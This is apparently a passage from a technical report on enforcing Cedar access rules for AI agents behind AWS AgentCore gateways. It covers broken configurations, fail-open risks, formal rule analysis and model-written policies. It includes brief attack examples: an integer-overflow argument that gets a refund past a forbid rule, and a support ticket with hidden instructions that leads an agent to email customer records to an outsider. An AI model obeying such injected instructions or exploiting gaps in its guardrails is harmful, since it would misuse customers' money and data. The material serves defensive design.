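A permit has no effect if its gateway, tool or user details differ from those in the request. Several common mismatches look the same to the agent but need different fixes.

| Mismatch | First visible sign | Recovery step |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway has a new identifier | Every call fails after a deployment, although nobody changed the rules | Recreate the rules with the new ARN |
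| A rule contains the wrong tool name | AgentCore rejects the rule, and the agent cannot use that tool | Join the target's name and the tool's name with three underscores |
| A test contains the wrong tool name | The test fails while the agent works | Correct the test |
| The login token has no group claim | One user or program lacks tools that others have | Inspect a real token and correct the group membership or type of login |
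| The token has no audience claim | Status 401, before the engine checks any rule | Have the gateway check client identifiers instead |

#### Recreated gateways

mgbec managed part of the project with Terraform, a program that creates cloud resources from configuration files. When Terraform replaced the gateway, AWS gave the new one a different identifier and ARN. All the rules still contained the old ARN, so none matched and default-deny took over. mgbec had to delete the rules and create them again.

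A rule covering every gateway would still work after the change, but the service rejects such rules when they apply to specific tools. mgbec interprets this restriction as deliberate isolation between gateways and recommends keeping each gateway for a long time. In AWS's CDK examples, the rule takes the gateway's ARN directly from the gateway object in the code, so redeploying should update the rules along with the gateway.

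The forbids stop matching too. This does no harm while no permit matches either, but if the shop recreates its refund permit during the repair and overlooks the forbid for trainees, trainees can issue refunds. Recreating the forbids first is safer. In a project like mgbec's, where a separate script attaches the engine, a replacement gateway may also start without an engine and allow every call until someone runs the script.

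#### Tool names

AgentCore builds a tool's full name by joining the name of its target (the service behind the gateway that provides the tool) and the tool's own name with three underscores. AWS's documentation is inconsistent about the number. The *Policy Overview* uses two in both its example rule and its example call, and the CDK examples use two in some places and three in others. A log from a working gateway, published by Classmethod, confirms that the number is three.

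AWS's integration examples state the three-underscore format correctly but don't follow it consistently. The sample rule permits `RefundTarget___process_refund`, but the sample code names the target `RefundTool`, and the test calls use `RefundTool__process_refund`, with only two underscores. The rule matches neither test call, so both would fail. The first is a $450 refund that should succeed. The second is a $750 refund that the rule should refuse, so a team that tested only for refusals would conclude that its limit was working.

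AgentCore should catch a wrong name in a rule when it checks the new rule against the gateway's tools. This check runs even in the validation mode that skips the others. During a lockout, the correct name may be missing from the agent's tool list, which omits denied tools, but it is still in the target's configuration.

#### Missing claims

mgbec found that AgentCore has no principal type for groups. A rule has to examine the user's tags instead, and Cognito puts group membership in a claim called `cognito:groups`. If the token lacks that claim, a permit that requires it never matches.

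Cognito's ID token describes the user and its access token describes what the client may reach, but both include the groups claim, according to AWS's *Authorization with Amazon Verified Permissions*. Switching between them is therefore unlikely to fix a missing claim. The claim may be missing because the user belongs to no group or because no user logged in. A program that logs in with its own credentials gets an access token without groups, so an agent can pass a test under a human login and then fail as an overnight job.

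A missing claim can also stop a forbid from matching, which allows requests it should block. The shop's rule against refunds by trainees applies only when the token contains a role. If the identity provider stops sending roles, a trainee can refund up to $500 under the general permit. The shop can prevent this by making the refund permit require a role too.

Classmethod's *I tried adding Cognito JWT authentication to AgentCore Gateway* (2026) notes that Cognito access tokens do not contain the audience claim, which names a token's intended recipient. A gateway that requires this claim therefore rejects them at login. AWS's sample Cognito configuration checks the client's identifier instead.

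### Loss of the encryption key

By default, AWS encrypts the rules with a key it owns, which requires no setup by customers. A company that must control its own encryption can instead use its own key in AWS Key Management Service (KMS). If AgentCore loses access to that key, it can no longer read the rules. According to AWS's *Encrypt your AgentCore policy engine with a customer-managed KMS key*, the engine then denies every request, and administrators cannot create, read, update or delete rules.

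AgentCore uses the key through two grants, which are standing permissions to perform particular cryptographic operations. One covers managing the rules, and the other covers evaluating them when a request arrives. AWS warns administrators to expect inconsistent behaviour if they revoke only one. For example, agents might keep working while nobody can edit the rules.

The first signs are a sudden wave of denials on every gateway that uses the engine and errors when an administrator tries to open a rule. Sometimes only the administrator gets errors, because their role has no access to the KMS key, and agents continue as normal. The message "The specified KMS key is not in a usable state" points to a key that is disabled, awaiting deletion or of the wrong type. An "Access denied" message points to missing permissions, a wrong ARN or a key that no longer exists. CloudTrail, AWS's log of administrative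 activity, records which operation KMS refused and who attempted it.

An administrator can restore access to the key by re-enabling it if it is disabled, or by correcting the key policy, the document that determines who may use it. If the key is awaiting deletion, the administrator can cancel the deletion and then re-enable the key. Once the key is deleted, neither it nor the readable text of the rules can be recovered. AWS does not let customers change an engine's key, so the team then has to build a new engine.

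The shop would need copies of its rules outside AgentCore, and AWS recommends keeping them in version control. It would then take these steps:

1. Create a new engine and load the saved rules. They still contain the right gateway ARN, because the gateway has not changed.
2. Add the new engine's ARN to the gateway's execution role, which until now could consult only the old one.
3. Attach the new engine to the gateway and test one call that the rules should allow and one that they should refuse.

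AWS's administrator policy includes four summary permissions for this emergency. They help an administrator identify which engines and rules are affected, but they don't replace a saved copy of the rules. A team should grant these permissions in advance, because otherwise it has to start the recovery by editing IAM.

AWS also recommends restricting who can disable or delete the key, and setting up break-glass access, which lets a few trusted people in during an emergency when normal access has failed. The shop's break-glass role would need permission to repair the key, read the summaries, update the gateway and assign its execution role. The shop should keep the role's credentials somewhere that doesn't depend on the agents, raise an alert whenever anyone uses them, and rehearse the procedure.

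Emergency rules also need testing before an incident. AWS suggests a shutdown rule that forbids every action on every resource, but warns in its tutorial that AgentCore rejects rules without a specific gateway ARN. To avoid losing time to this during an incident, a team can create the shutdown rule for its own gateway beforehand, leave it in log-only mode, and activate it when needed.

### Updates that remove the checks

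Attaching an engine, or changing its mode, requires the `UpdateGateway` operation, which replaces the gateway's whole configuration. Several times during the project, mgbec attached the policy engine without repeating the interceptor settings, and this removed the interceptors.

AWS's *update_gateway* rejects an update that omits the gateway's name, execution role or login type, but accepts one that omits the interceptors or policy engine, because those fields are optional. AWS's example command for attaching a policy engine contains no interceptor settings, so anyone who uses it on a gateway with interceptors risks losing them.

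The loss of an interceptor is hard to notice because agents keep working. In mgbec's project, they would have had no hourly limit and would have received unredacted personal data. mgbec found that the logs record a tool's full reply before the redactor edits it, so they would not have shown that redaction had stopped. The reliable test is to log in as a user who should receive redacted data and check the reply.

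Duo, which sells login and access control, offers an interceptor that allows or denies each tool call. Nirmata's Kyverno design also depends on an interceptor. If an update removes such an interceptor and the gateway has no policy engine of its own, nothing checks whether each tool call is allowed.

#### Does omitting the engine detach it?

Updating an AgentCore gateway without resending its policy engine configuration probably removes that configuration, although the published reports of lost settings concern interceptors. Trend Micro's *Configure Policy Engine for AgentCore Gateway* describes the update as a full replacement. PolicyLayer's *gateway_update* reproduces the description of an AWS Labs tool for the same update, which warns that existing values will be replaced unless the caller sends every field from the original creation request. AWS also documents that omitting one optional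 field, the level of error detail, returns the gateway to generic error messages.

Classmethod's *I Tried Enabling MCP 2026-07-28 on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway* adds weaker support. Its test gateway accepted two versions of MCP, and the command to add a third had to list all three because the new list replaced the old one. The caller sent that field, though, and an omitted field might behave differently. The article also shows that people update gateways for reasons unrelated to security. Its published command includes neither an engine nor interceptors, so a team that has them would need to add them before running it.

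A team can test in a few minutes, on a spare gateway, whether an unrelated update removes the policy engine. It attaches an engine, changes only the gateway's description, and then runs `get-gateway` with the query `policyEngineConfiguration`. According to Trend Micro, a result of `null` means the gateway has no engine, and agents can call any of its tools with no check beyond login.

Until then it makes sense to assume that omission detaches the engine. The safe procedure is to read the current configuration, change one part and send everything back. This sketch in Python switches an engine to log-only mode:

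```python
current = client.get_gateway(gatewayIdentifier=gateway_id)

fields = [
    "name", "description", "roleArn",
    "protocolType", "protocolConfiguration",
    "authorizerType", "authorizerConfiguration",
    "kmsKeyArn", "interceptorConfigurations",
    "policyEngineConfiguration", "exceptionLevel",
]
update = {f: current[f] for f in fields if f in current}
update["policyEngineConfiguration"]["mode"] = "LOG_ONLY"

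client.update_gateway(gatewayIdentifier=gateway_id, **update)
```

The list covers the fields in the current API reference. If AWS adds a setting, the script will drop it until someone extends the list, so it is worth saving the configuration before each update and comparing it with the result. The team can then restore any missing settings from the saved copy with another update.

Two tools that manage the same gateway can undo each other's work even if each is correct on its own. mgbec settled on always running Terraform first, then a script that attaches the engine and the interceptor while preserving the other settings. This works only if someone runs the script after every Terraform change.

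The first visible sign of a detached engine may be a longer tool list. In the shop, a trainee's agent would now find `process_refund` and `send_email`. Few people would report that as a fault, so a scheduled check is better. Trend Micro's automated security checks include one for a missing engine, which it rates as a medium risk. Testing only for `null` would miss an engine in log-only mode, so the shop should check the mode too. It could also regularly call a harmless tool that the rules forbid, and raise an alarm if the call succeeds.

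By contrast, Enkrypt AI's gateway for MCP servers merges each server configuration update with the stored version and leaves unsent fields unchanged, so forgetting a field cannot remove a safeguard. The disadvantages are that old settings stay in place until someone deliberately removes them, and that the update request alone no longer describes the full configuration.

### When the checker itself fails

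A gateway that cannot get a decision on a call either refuses it, which is called failing closed, or allows it, which is called failing open. In enforce mode, AgentCore fails closed when its role lacks the policy permissions and when the engine cannot read its rules.

Amazon Verified Permissions, AWS's Cedar service for ordinary applications, behaves differently after losing a key. Its decisions may become stale or inaccurate, according to AWS's *Encrypting Resources in Amazon Verified Permissions*. Old decisions keep an application running, but they can also let someone keep access that an administrator has just withdrawn.

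Google's incident report on its cloud outage of 12 June 2025 shows the risk of making services depend on an authorisation check. Service Control, the component that checks requests to Google's cloud services for authorisation and usage quotas, was given code for new quota checks in late May. Google added the code without proper error handling or a switch to introduce it gradually. On 12 June someone added a policy with blank fields, which Google's databases copied around the world within seconds. The new code could not handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed in region after region. Customers first saw a surge of errors from services that were otherwise healthy.

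Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes and turned off the faulty code path within about forty. The largest regions took longer to recover, up to two hours and forty minutes in one case, because so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they read from. Google promised to isolate the component's functions and make them fail open, so that a broken check would no longer block requests.

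Failing open is a reasonable choice for quotas. If Google skips a quota check for an hour, some customers exceed their allowance, but this does little harm compared with a worldwide outage. The argument for failing open is strongest where the check mostly stops minor excesses and many people depend on the service. It also applies when refusal is dangerous, as when an agent has to shut down overheating equipment.

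Failing open is riskier for an agent that moves money. If the shop's gateway failed open, the $500 limit would stop applying whenever the engine failed, and a payment may be impossible to recover. An attacker who could crash or overload the engine could also bypass every rule. Failing closed would delay some refunds, but staff can issue those by hand.

The decision therefore depends on what an unchecked action could do and how easily someone could reverse it. Both vary by tool, but AgentCore sets the engine's mode for a whole gateway. A team that wants harmless lookups to continue during a policy failure could put them behind a separate gateway that does not depend on the same engine. Order lookups may not be harmless, because they can expose customers' personal data.

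Google's outage also shows why rule changes need as much care as code changes. According to AWS, a new rule applies to every gateway that shares the engine, as long as the rule's scope matches the request. A company with many agents can limit the damage from a bad rule by giving important gateways their own engines and changing one engine at a time.

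## Formal analysis: rules that allow more or less than their authors meant

A rule can name the right gateway, tool and claims, load without an error, and still allow or refuse the wrong requests. Software can find many of these mistakes before any agent runs, because Cedar is simple enough to translate into logical formulas. However, rule authors write one of the most permissive patterns on purpose, and AWS has taught it.

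### Permitting every tool, then forbidding some

The pattern starts with a single permit for all users and all tools on a gateway, then adds forbids for the exceptions. AWS published a tutorial on it on 1 June 2026, which HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* reproduces in full. The tutorial's reasoning is that the engine denies by default, so a team first needs a baseline permit:

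```
permit (
  principal,
  action,
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
);
```

An engine needs at least one permit, but that permit doesn't have to cover every tool. Suppose the shop's gateway has grown to 20 tools, and agents should use 17 of them. The shop can permit everything and forbid three tools, or it can permit the 17 by name. Both versions give the same decisions until a developer adds a 21st tool, `delete_customer`, which the first version permits and the second denies.

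| | Permit all, forbid 3 | Permit 17 by name |
|---|---|---|
| Tools allowed before the change | 17 | 17 |
| Tools allowed after the change | 18 | 17 |
| Work needed to keep the new tool blocked | Write a forbid | None |
| First sign that someone forgot a rule | Possibly a deleted customer | An agent cannot do its job |

If T is the set of tools on the gateway, N the set of forbidden tools and L the set of permitted ones, the first version allows T ∖ N and the second allows T ∩ L. Adding an unlisted tool to T enlarges the first set and leaves the second unchanged. In the first version, the engine still denies by default, but the baseline permit matches every request, so in practice the gateway allows by default. The new tool also appears in agents' tool lists immediately.

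The tutorial's example, an agent that answers questions about insurance claims through five tools, has gaps of this kind. One `forbid` rule is meant to deny all tools to users in restricted locations, but it lists the five tools by name, so those users could call any tool added later. Another keeps users in the EU away from individual claim records by blocking two lookup tools, but it does not block `text_to_sql`, which may be able to retrieve the same records. The tutorial also describes audit logs as part of administrators' access, but no Cedar rule stops a policyholder from calling `query_login_audit`. The complete design has other defences, including database permissions that limit what each query returns and an interceptor that checks a table of allowed tools, but a team that copies only the Cedar rules gets neither of these.

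The rules for a medical agent in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) start the same way, with a rule named `default_allow` that permits every action on every resource.

The baseline prevents a lockout on the first day, and is reasonable where no user could do harm with any of the tools. Apart from the organisational pressures that lead teams to grant too much, its main attraction is that it is short, but a list of tools is rarely too long to write. AWS's *Limitations* allows 1,000 rules per engine and 10 KB per rule, enough for about 200 tool names like the shop's.

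### Rules that fail during evaluation

Permit-all baselines are especially risky because Cedar ignores any rule whose evaluation ends in an error, even a forbid rule. One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023) describes a case in which one rule permits connections to every endpoint and a second forbids connections to the administrators' endpoint unless `context.viaAdminNetwork == true`. The application sets that attribute to true for calls from the administrators' network, but omits it for other calls instead of setting it to false. For those other calls, evaluating the forbid rule causes an error, so Cedar ignores the rule and permits connections that its author meant to block.

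When an outsider tries to connect, `viaAdminNetwork` is missing, so Cedar reports an error and drops the forbid. The permit still matches, and the outsider gets in. Administrators get in too, because the exception applies to them, so the forbid never blocks anyone. Cedar returns the error alongside its decision, but an application that reads only the decision gets an ordinary allow.

The shop could make the same mistake with a rule that only managers may refund more than $200:

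```
forbid (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
when { context.input.amount > 200 }
unless { principal.getTag("role") == "manager" };
```

If a user's token has no role, a $450 refund causes an error at `getTag`. Cedar ignores the forbid, and the shop's general permit for refunds up to $500 allows the payment. The guarded version checks that the tag exists before reading it:

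```
unless {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "manager"
};
```

Now a missing role makes the exception false, so the forbid applies and the engine denies the refund. One Cloud Please also suggests that teams that run Cedar themselves always set the attribute and treat any evaluation error as a denial.

A guard prevents the error, but the rule's wording still determines what happens when the information is missing. In the insurance tutorial, an interceptor looks up each user's location and adds it to the call as `geography`. The EU rule forbids a call when `geography` is present and equals "EU". The table compares that form with others, assuming the baseline permit is in place in every row but the last.

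| Rule | Effect of a missing `geography` | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid when it is "EU", with no guard | Error, so Cedar ignores the forbid | Allow |
| Forbid when it is present and "EU" | The forbid does not match | Allow |
| Forbid unless it is present and "US" | The forbid matches | Deny |
| Permit only when it is present and "US", with no baseline | No permit matches | Deny |

The tutorial uses the second form. If an update removes the interceptor, as happened in mgbec's project, the location may be missing, and the EU restriction then no longer applies. The interceptor also labels any user missing from its lookup table as "UNKNOWN", which matches neither the EU rule nor the one for restricted locations, so an EU customer missing from the table would get the same access as one in the United States. For a legal restriction, listing the allowed locations is safer than listing the blocked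 ones.

#### A spelling mistake that blocks emergency access

With a permit, an error has the opposite effect. One Cloud Please gives the example of a rule that allows logins from a company's primary site, or from anywhere by a special emergency account:

```
when {
  context.isPrimarySite == true ||
  principal.isBreakGlasEntity == true
};
```

The second attribute should be `isBreakGlassEntity`. Cedar evaluates `||` from left to right and stops as soon as one side is true, so it normally never reaches the misspelt name. If the primary site fails and someone logs in from elsewhere with the emergency account, Cedar evaluates the second side, finds no such attribute, ignores the permit and refuses the login.

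A team would never find this mistake through ordinary use. A log-only trial would expose it only if someone used the emergency account from outside the primary site during the trial. The team can find it by testing that login or by checking the rule against a schema.

### What schema validation catches

AgentCore generates its schema from the tools on the gateway, with an action for each tool and a type for each argument. Cedar's validator checks a rule against the schema and reports names that don't exist, comparisons between incompatible types, and optional attributes that the rule reads without first checking that they exist. It would have caught both of One Cloud Please's mistakes. In the shop, it would reject `context.input.amuont`, and also `amount <= "500"`, because the quotation marks turn the limit into text.

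The validator also warns about conditions that can never be true and about some deceptive characters. For example, a Latin "a" and a Cyrillic "а" can look identical, so a rule may appear to name the right tool when it does not.

Cedar's developers have proved that a rule which passes validation cannot produce most kinds of error, as long as the requests also fit the schema. One exception matters for limits on money. Cedar stores whole numbers in 64 bits and reports an error if a sum is too large, and the validator does not look for this. Suppose the refund tool takes a separate shipping amount, and the shop relies on a permit-all baseline with this forbid:

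```
when { context.input.amount + context.input.shipping > 500 }
```

An attacker gets the model to send an amount of 5,000 and a shipping amount of 9,223,372,036,854,775,807, the largest number Cedar can hold. The sum overflows, Cedar ignores the forbid, and the call reaches the tool. The shop may then lose $5,000, depending on how the tool handles the shipping figure. If the shop instead writes the limit into its permit, as `amount + shipping <= 500`, and has no baseline, the same error results in a denial. Limits should therefore go in permits where possible.

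A valid rule can also become invalid when a tool changes. AWS maps `integer` arguments to Cedar's whole-number type and `number` arguments to a separate decimal type. If the refund tool's developer changes the amount from `integer` to `number` to allow cents, the comparison `amount <= 500` no longer fits the schema. The permit would then stop working, and a forbid with a similar comparison would stop blocking requests. Cedar's documentation advises teams to review their rules after every schema change.

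### What analysis of the rules catches

A rule can be free of type errors and still make no sense. Cedar Analysis, a set of open-source tools, translates rules into formulas and passes them to a program called a solver. The solver either finds values that make a formula true or proves that there are none. It covers every request the schema allows, including those nobody thought to test.

Let A(r) mean that the rules allow request r. To check whether a permit can ever take effect, the solver looks for any r with A(r). To check whether it allows everything, the solver looks for a request to the same tool with ¬A(r). To check whether an edit has loosened the rules, it looks for a request that the new rules allow and the old ones refuse:

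A_new(r) ∧ ¬A_old(r)

AWS illustrates the checks with faulty rules for refunds and bulk discounts. The same mistakes fit easily into the shop's rules.

**A permit that never allows anything.** The shop wants both support workers and managers to issue refunds, but an author writes `role == "support" && role == "manager"` (tag syntax omitted) instead of using `||`. One role cannot equal two different words, so the solver proves that no request satisfies the condition. Under default-deny, neither group can issue refunds.

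**A permit can allow every request by mistake.** The shop wants to allow refunds between $100 and $500, and the author writes `amount >= 100 || amount <= 500`. Every number satisfies at least one side, so a $50,000 refund passes. The author needed `&&`. A reviewer who sees the right two numbers can easily miss the wrong operator between them.

A mistyped forbid rule can cancel a permit. Suppose a permit allows refunds up to $500, and somebody adds a forbid to block very large refunds but types `amount < 1000` instead of `amount > 1000`. Every refund the permit covers is below $1,000, so the forbid cancels the permit completely. Each rule makes sense by itself, so only analysing them together finds the problem. Overlap alone is not a mistake, since the shop's forbid for trainees deliberately overlaps with the general permit and leaves it in effect for everyone else.

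**An edit that looks stricter but is looser.** The shop permits refunds up to $500 unless the item is a gift card. A colleague adds a condition to the exception:

```
  when { context.input.amount <= 500 }
- unless { context.input.category == "gift_card" };
+ unless { context.input.category == "gift_card" &&
+          context.input.amount > 200 };
```

The extra condition narrows the exception, so the permit now covers gift-card refunds up to $200, even though the longer rule looks more restrictive. The solver can return an example of a request that the old version refused and the new one allows, such as a $150 gift-card refund. Adding a condition with `&&` to a permit's `when` clause makes the rules stricter, but adding one to its `unless` clause makes them looser. The effects are reversed for a forbid.

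According to AWS, AgentCore analyses the whole set of rules when a team attaches them to a gateway, and rejects the operation with an explanation if it finds a logical error. AWS also offers an open-source command-line tool that compares old and new rules and reports, for each action, whether the new version is equivalent or more permissive. A team could run it on every proposed change and ask a second person to approve any change it reports as more permissive.

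### What IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS turns off

AgentCore lets a rule's author choose what happens when the checks find a problem. According to AWS's *CreatePolicy*, the default setting, `FAIL_ON_ANY_FINDINGS`, prevents the rule from being created. With `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS`, the analyser still runs, but its findings don't prevent creation. The setting doesn't affect how the engine evaluates or enforces the rule afterwards. AWS recommends the default for production and `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS` for tests, schema changes, and authors who understand and accept the findings.

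Some published examples use the permissive setting. AWS's guide to log-only testing uses it for a guardrail rule against violent language, where a mistake could not affect any request because the rule only logs. Jinno used it for a similar rule that was enforced. A developer who copies either command for an ordinary rule loses the protection against the mistakes described above. This is most dangerous for a forbid rule, because a faulty one can leave a gateway open without any visible failure.

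The documented reply to a request to create a rule contains a status and the reasons for it, but no separate field for findings. A deployment script that uses `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS` should therefore not assume that an active rule is sound. It is safer to run the open-source analysis separately and keep its output.

AgentCore's setting still runs the analysis, but Amazon Verified Permissions has an `OFF` mode in which, according to AWS's *ValidationSettings*, neither the service nor Cedar validates anything.

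AWS says its analysis flags rules that allow everything, so the default setting may reject the permit-all baseline. Teams may then be tempted to switch to `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS`, which suppresses every other finding about that rule as well as the expected one.

AWS's *class PolicyValidationMode* shows a rule described as "Allow all actions unless user is suspended", whose condition reads `principal.suspended`. According to AWS's schema constraints, users who log in with a token have only tags, not custom attributes, so the default validation setting should reject this rule. If somebody bypassed that check and the rule was the only permit, Cedar would hit an error on every request, ignore the rule and deny access to everyone.

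### What analysis cannot know

None of these checks can show whether a consistent rule is the one the business wanted. AWS's refund example uses `<` where the stated limit calls for `<=`, but it passes every general check because its condition is true for some amounts and false for others. According to Cedar's documentation, Cedar is responsible for evaluating rules correctly, and its users are responsible for writing rules that express what they want.

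The refund example has a second problem that the checks cannot detect. It permits refunds by a user whose `username` is "John". If John leaves and a new employee receives the same username, that employee inherits the right to issue refunds. Cedar recommends permanent identifiers that nobody can reuse, and AgentCore provides one for each user in the principal's `id`.

Order of operations can also produce a plausible rule with the wrong meaning. One Cloud Please describes a rule that should let owners open their files unless the files are restricted:

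```
if resource.owner == principal then true else false &&
resource.isRestricted == false
```

Cedar reads everything after `else` as one expression, so the restriction never applies to owners. Putting parentheses around the whole `if` expression fixes this. The rule's types are all correct, and it allows some requests and refuses others, so finding the mistake automatically requires somebody to ask the solver a specific question, such as whether anyone can open a restricted file.

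Plain-language descriptions can be wrong too. The insurance tutorial includes a forbid rule that stops policyholders from viewing a summary of all claims, but later describes the same rule as permitting access only for policyholders, which is the reverse. A reviewer relying on that description would have approved the wrong rule.

A team can make its intention checkable by writing down two boundaries, as Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, do. A floor is a set of requests that the rules must allow, and a ceiling is the set beyond which they must allow nothing. For the shop's refunds, both would consist of requests from users who are not trainees, for amounts up to and including $500. Writing R for the requests the rules allow, the solver then checks that

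floor ⊆ R ⊆ ceiling

AWS's `<` would fail this test because the floor includes a refund of exactly $500. The test would also properly check the trainee rule, because deleting that rule would allow requests above the ceiling.

The boundaries are rules too, so they can also be wrong. Vatsa and colleagues describe a musician who lets band members download an album. If the schema records each user's role as a word, the condition becomes `principal.role == "band member"`, which lets in the members of every band. A correct condition has to check that the user belongs to the album's band. Once a reviewer has accepted the faulty condition, no later check can detect the mistake, because the boundary contains it too.

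### Rules written by language models

Writing boundaries and rules by hand takes effort, so teams increasingly ask a language model to write them. In AgentCore, an administrator describes a rule in English and a model translates it into Cedar. The service then checks the result against the schema and with Cedar Analysis, and sends any errors back for correction. AWS reports that this loop improves accuracy significantly but gives no figures. The loop tests for general faults such as impossible conditions, so a coherent rule that misreads the request can pass. The administrator also has to name any custom claims in the description, such as `role` for the shop's trainee rule.

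Two studies from the Stevens Institute of Technology measured how often models write correct rules. In the first, Vatsa and colleagues built AutoCedar, which breaks a written requirement into small conditions, asks a person or a second model to approve each one, and calculates floors and ceilings from them. A model then writes the Cedar rules. If the rules fall below a floor or above a ceiling, the solver gives the model an example of a wrongly decided request, and the model tries again.

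AutoCedar succeeded on all 221 tasks in the CedarBench benchmark, with GPT-5.5 at a low reasoning setting and with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, each task took fewer than three attempts and cost less than five cents. But every task came with its schema and boundaries already written, so the result shows that a model can satisfy a precise specification, not that it can work out what somebody meant.

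In the second, more informative test, Vatsa and colleagues used 200 plain-English requirements for which a separate program had compiled reference rules. With GPT-6-Luna, AutoCedar's rules allowed exactly the same requests as the reference rules in 178 cases. When the same model wrote the rules directly, without the boundaries or feedback, they matched in 132.

The second study, by Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) in *RAISE*, tested stronger models on 375 new requirements, with one attempt at each. The requirements combined conditions such as separation of duties, time limits and exceptions. GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar for 98% of them and Claude Opus 5 for all of them, but only about a third of their answers passed every boundary check.

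| Test | Model and method | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| 200 requirements with reference rules (Vatsa and colleagues) | GPT-6-Luna, direct | 66% |
| | GPT-6-Luna, AutoCedar | 89% |
| 316 access requests based on real requirements documents (Vatsa and colleagues) | GPT-6-Luna, direct | 34% |
| | GPT-6-Luna, AutoCedar | 85% |
| 375 requirements, one attempt (Zhou and colleagues) | GPT-6 Astra | 34% |
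| | Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
| | Qwen3.5-9B, after special training | 47% |
| | Qwen3.8-27B, after special training | 48% |

The rows are not directly comparable. The test with 316 requests scores individual decisions, and counts a request as wrong if the model's schema could not express it. The other tests require a whole set of rules to be right. Zhou and colleagues also graded against boundaries that AutoCedar had generated, which can be wrong. The specially trained models learned from data built in the same way, so part of their lead may come from learning to interpret ambiguous sentences as AutoCedar does. Newer models may do better than any of these. Even so, successful loading is weak evidence that a rule is correct, since nearly all the frontier models' wrong answers were valid Cedar.

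A requirement from Zhou and colleagues' data shows how a model can go wrong. It lets finance managers issue payments only during business hours. The invoice must also be approved, unless the manager is on the corporate network. If B stands for business hours, A for an approved invoice and N for the corporate network, the requirement is B ∧ (A ∨ N). A natural way to write it is one permit for approved invoices during business hours and another for the corporate network, which gives (B ∧ A) ∨ N. A manager on the corporate network can then issue payments at midnight. The exception was meant to remove only the need for approval, but it also removes the time limit.

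#### Do the mistakes allow too much or too little?

Most of AutoCedar's mistakes allowed too much. It completed 197 of the 200 cases with reference rules, and 19 of the results were wrong. Sixteen allowed requests that the reference refused, two refused requests that the reference allowed, and one did both. If both directions were equally likely, a split as uneven as 16 to 2 would occur about once in 760 trials. All 19 sets of rules had passed their own boundary checks, so the mistakes were in the boundaries. A model rather than a person approved the conditions in these experiments, and a careful human reviewer might have caught some of the mistakes.

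Rules that GPT-6-Luna wrote directly seem to have the same tendency, though the evidence is less exact. On requirements for a medical records system, the model used generic resources and broad actions, and its rules correctly decided only 51 of the 189 requests they could express. People who compared excerpts of the two sets of rules criticised the set the model wrote directly for its broad permits.

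Mondl and colleagues, who work at the company Sondera, found mostly refusals when they replayed recorded runs of a medical agent through Cedar rules. They had used Gemini 3 Pro to translate the agent's 88-rule policy into Cedar, with automatic checks and a second model as critic. They also added some constraints from existing code. In one set of 300 runs on ordinary tasks, the agent tried to change a medical record in 86 runs, and the Cedar rules blocked 85 of those.

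The paper treats this as a sign of broad coverage, because earlier hand-written safeguards had implemented only 23 of the 88 rules. It did not measure whether the agent could still do its job. Two of the rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before a change. A live agent could respond to the refusal by asking for confirmation and trying again, but a recorded one cannot. The result therefore doesn't show that the rules are too strict, but a team that enforced them without further testing would risk blocking nearly every update to a record.

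The same rules also allow too much in places, because they start from `default_allow`. One forbid is supposed to stop the agent from searching clinical records without a patient identifier, but it only matches calls that contain the text `"patient_id":null`, so a call that leaves the field out goes through. The forbid that requires confirmation applies only if the request contains information about the session. If that information is missing, the agent can change the record without asking.

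Specific feedback from a solver can correct many such mistakes. When Zhou and colleagues told a trained 9-billion-parameter model which checks its rules had failed and gave it example requests, its success rate rose from 43% to 64%. Telling it only that it had failed added two percentage points. A team without a full set of boundaries can instead use a short list of requests that must pass and requests that must fail. For the shop, the list would include a $500 refund by a support worker, a $501 refund, a refund by a trainee and one by a user with no role.

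## Reasoning about sequences: rules for single calls and chained tool calls

The shop's refund rule could pass all of those tests and still let an agent pay out $9,000, because it checks each call separately. If the agent issued twenty refunds of $450, Cedar would permit every one because each is within the $500 limit. Rules for single calls can also be too strict if they permit one action but refuse another that it depends on.

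### Harmless calls with a harmful result

A lower limit would not solve the problem. At $100 per refund, an agent could still pay out $9,000 in ninety calls, and the rule would block many legitimate refunds. Brooker (2026), an engineer at AWS, suggests allowing one refund per order, for no more than the purchase price. Total refunds then can't exceed what customers paid, even if an attacker controls the model completely. Enforcing this requires a record of which orders have already been refunded, which a single-call rule doesn't have but the shop's payment system probably does.

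Data can leak through a similar gap. WorkOS's *Securing agentic apps* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an agent reads a support ticket containing hidden instructions, queries a database for customer records, writes them to a file and emails the file to an outsider. The agent's role permits each of these calls. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) points out that a token authorising an agent to read documents and send email does not include the condition that the agent must not leak the documents by email.

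Stricter conditions on a tool call's arguments help only when the right values are known in advance. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the request "refund the person who sent me money last week" as an example. The agent learns the recipient and the amount only when it reads the transaction history, so nobody can write them into a rule beforehand. A list of allowed tools would have to include `send_money`, which would permit sending any amount to any account.

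### Permitted calls with forbidden prerequisites

Suppose the shop permits `process_refund` but forgets to permit `get_order`. When a member of staff asks for a refund on a broken item, the agent can't look up the price. It may not even try, because the gateway hides tools that the rules would always deny. It might instead take the amount from the customer's message. The refund rule accepts any amount up to $500, so the missing permit can make the refund less safe as well as harder to complete.

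A team can find many such gaps by writing down where each argument of a permitted tool comes from. In the shop, the amount for `process_refund` and the address for `send_email` both come from `get_order`. If L is the set of permitted tools and pre(t) is the set of tools whose results t needs, the rules should satisfy

t ∈ L ⇒ pre(t) ⊆ L

The condition applies to the prerequisites too, so a chain of four tools needs four permits. The list will not be complete, because an agent may use a route nobody expected.

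### How false denials accumulate

Even a low rate of wrong refusals can interrupt many long tasks. If the rules wrongly refuse each call with probability p, independently of the others, a task of n calls has no wrong refusals with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At 2% per call, the probabilities are as follows:

| Calls in the task | Chance of no false denial |
|---|---|
| 5 | 90% |
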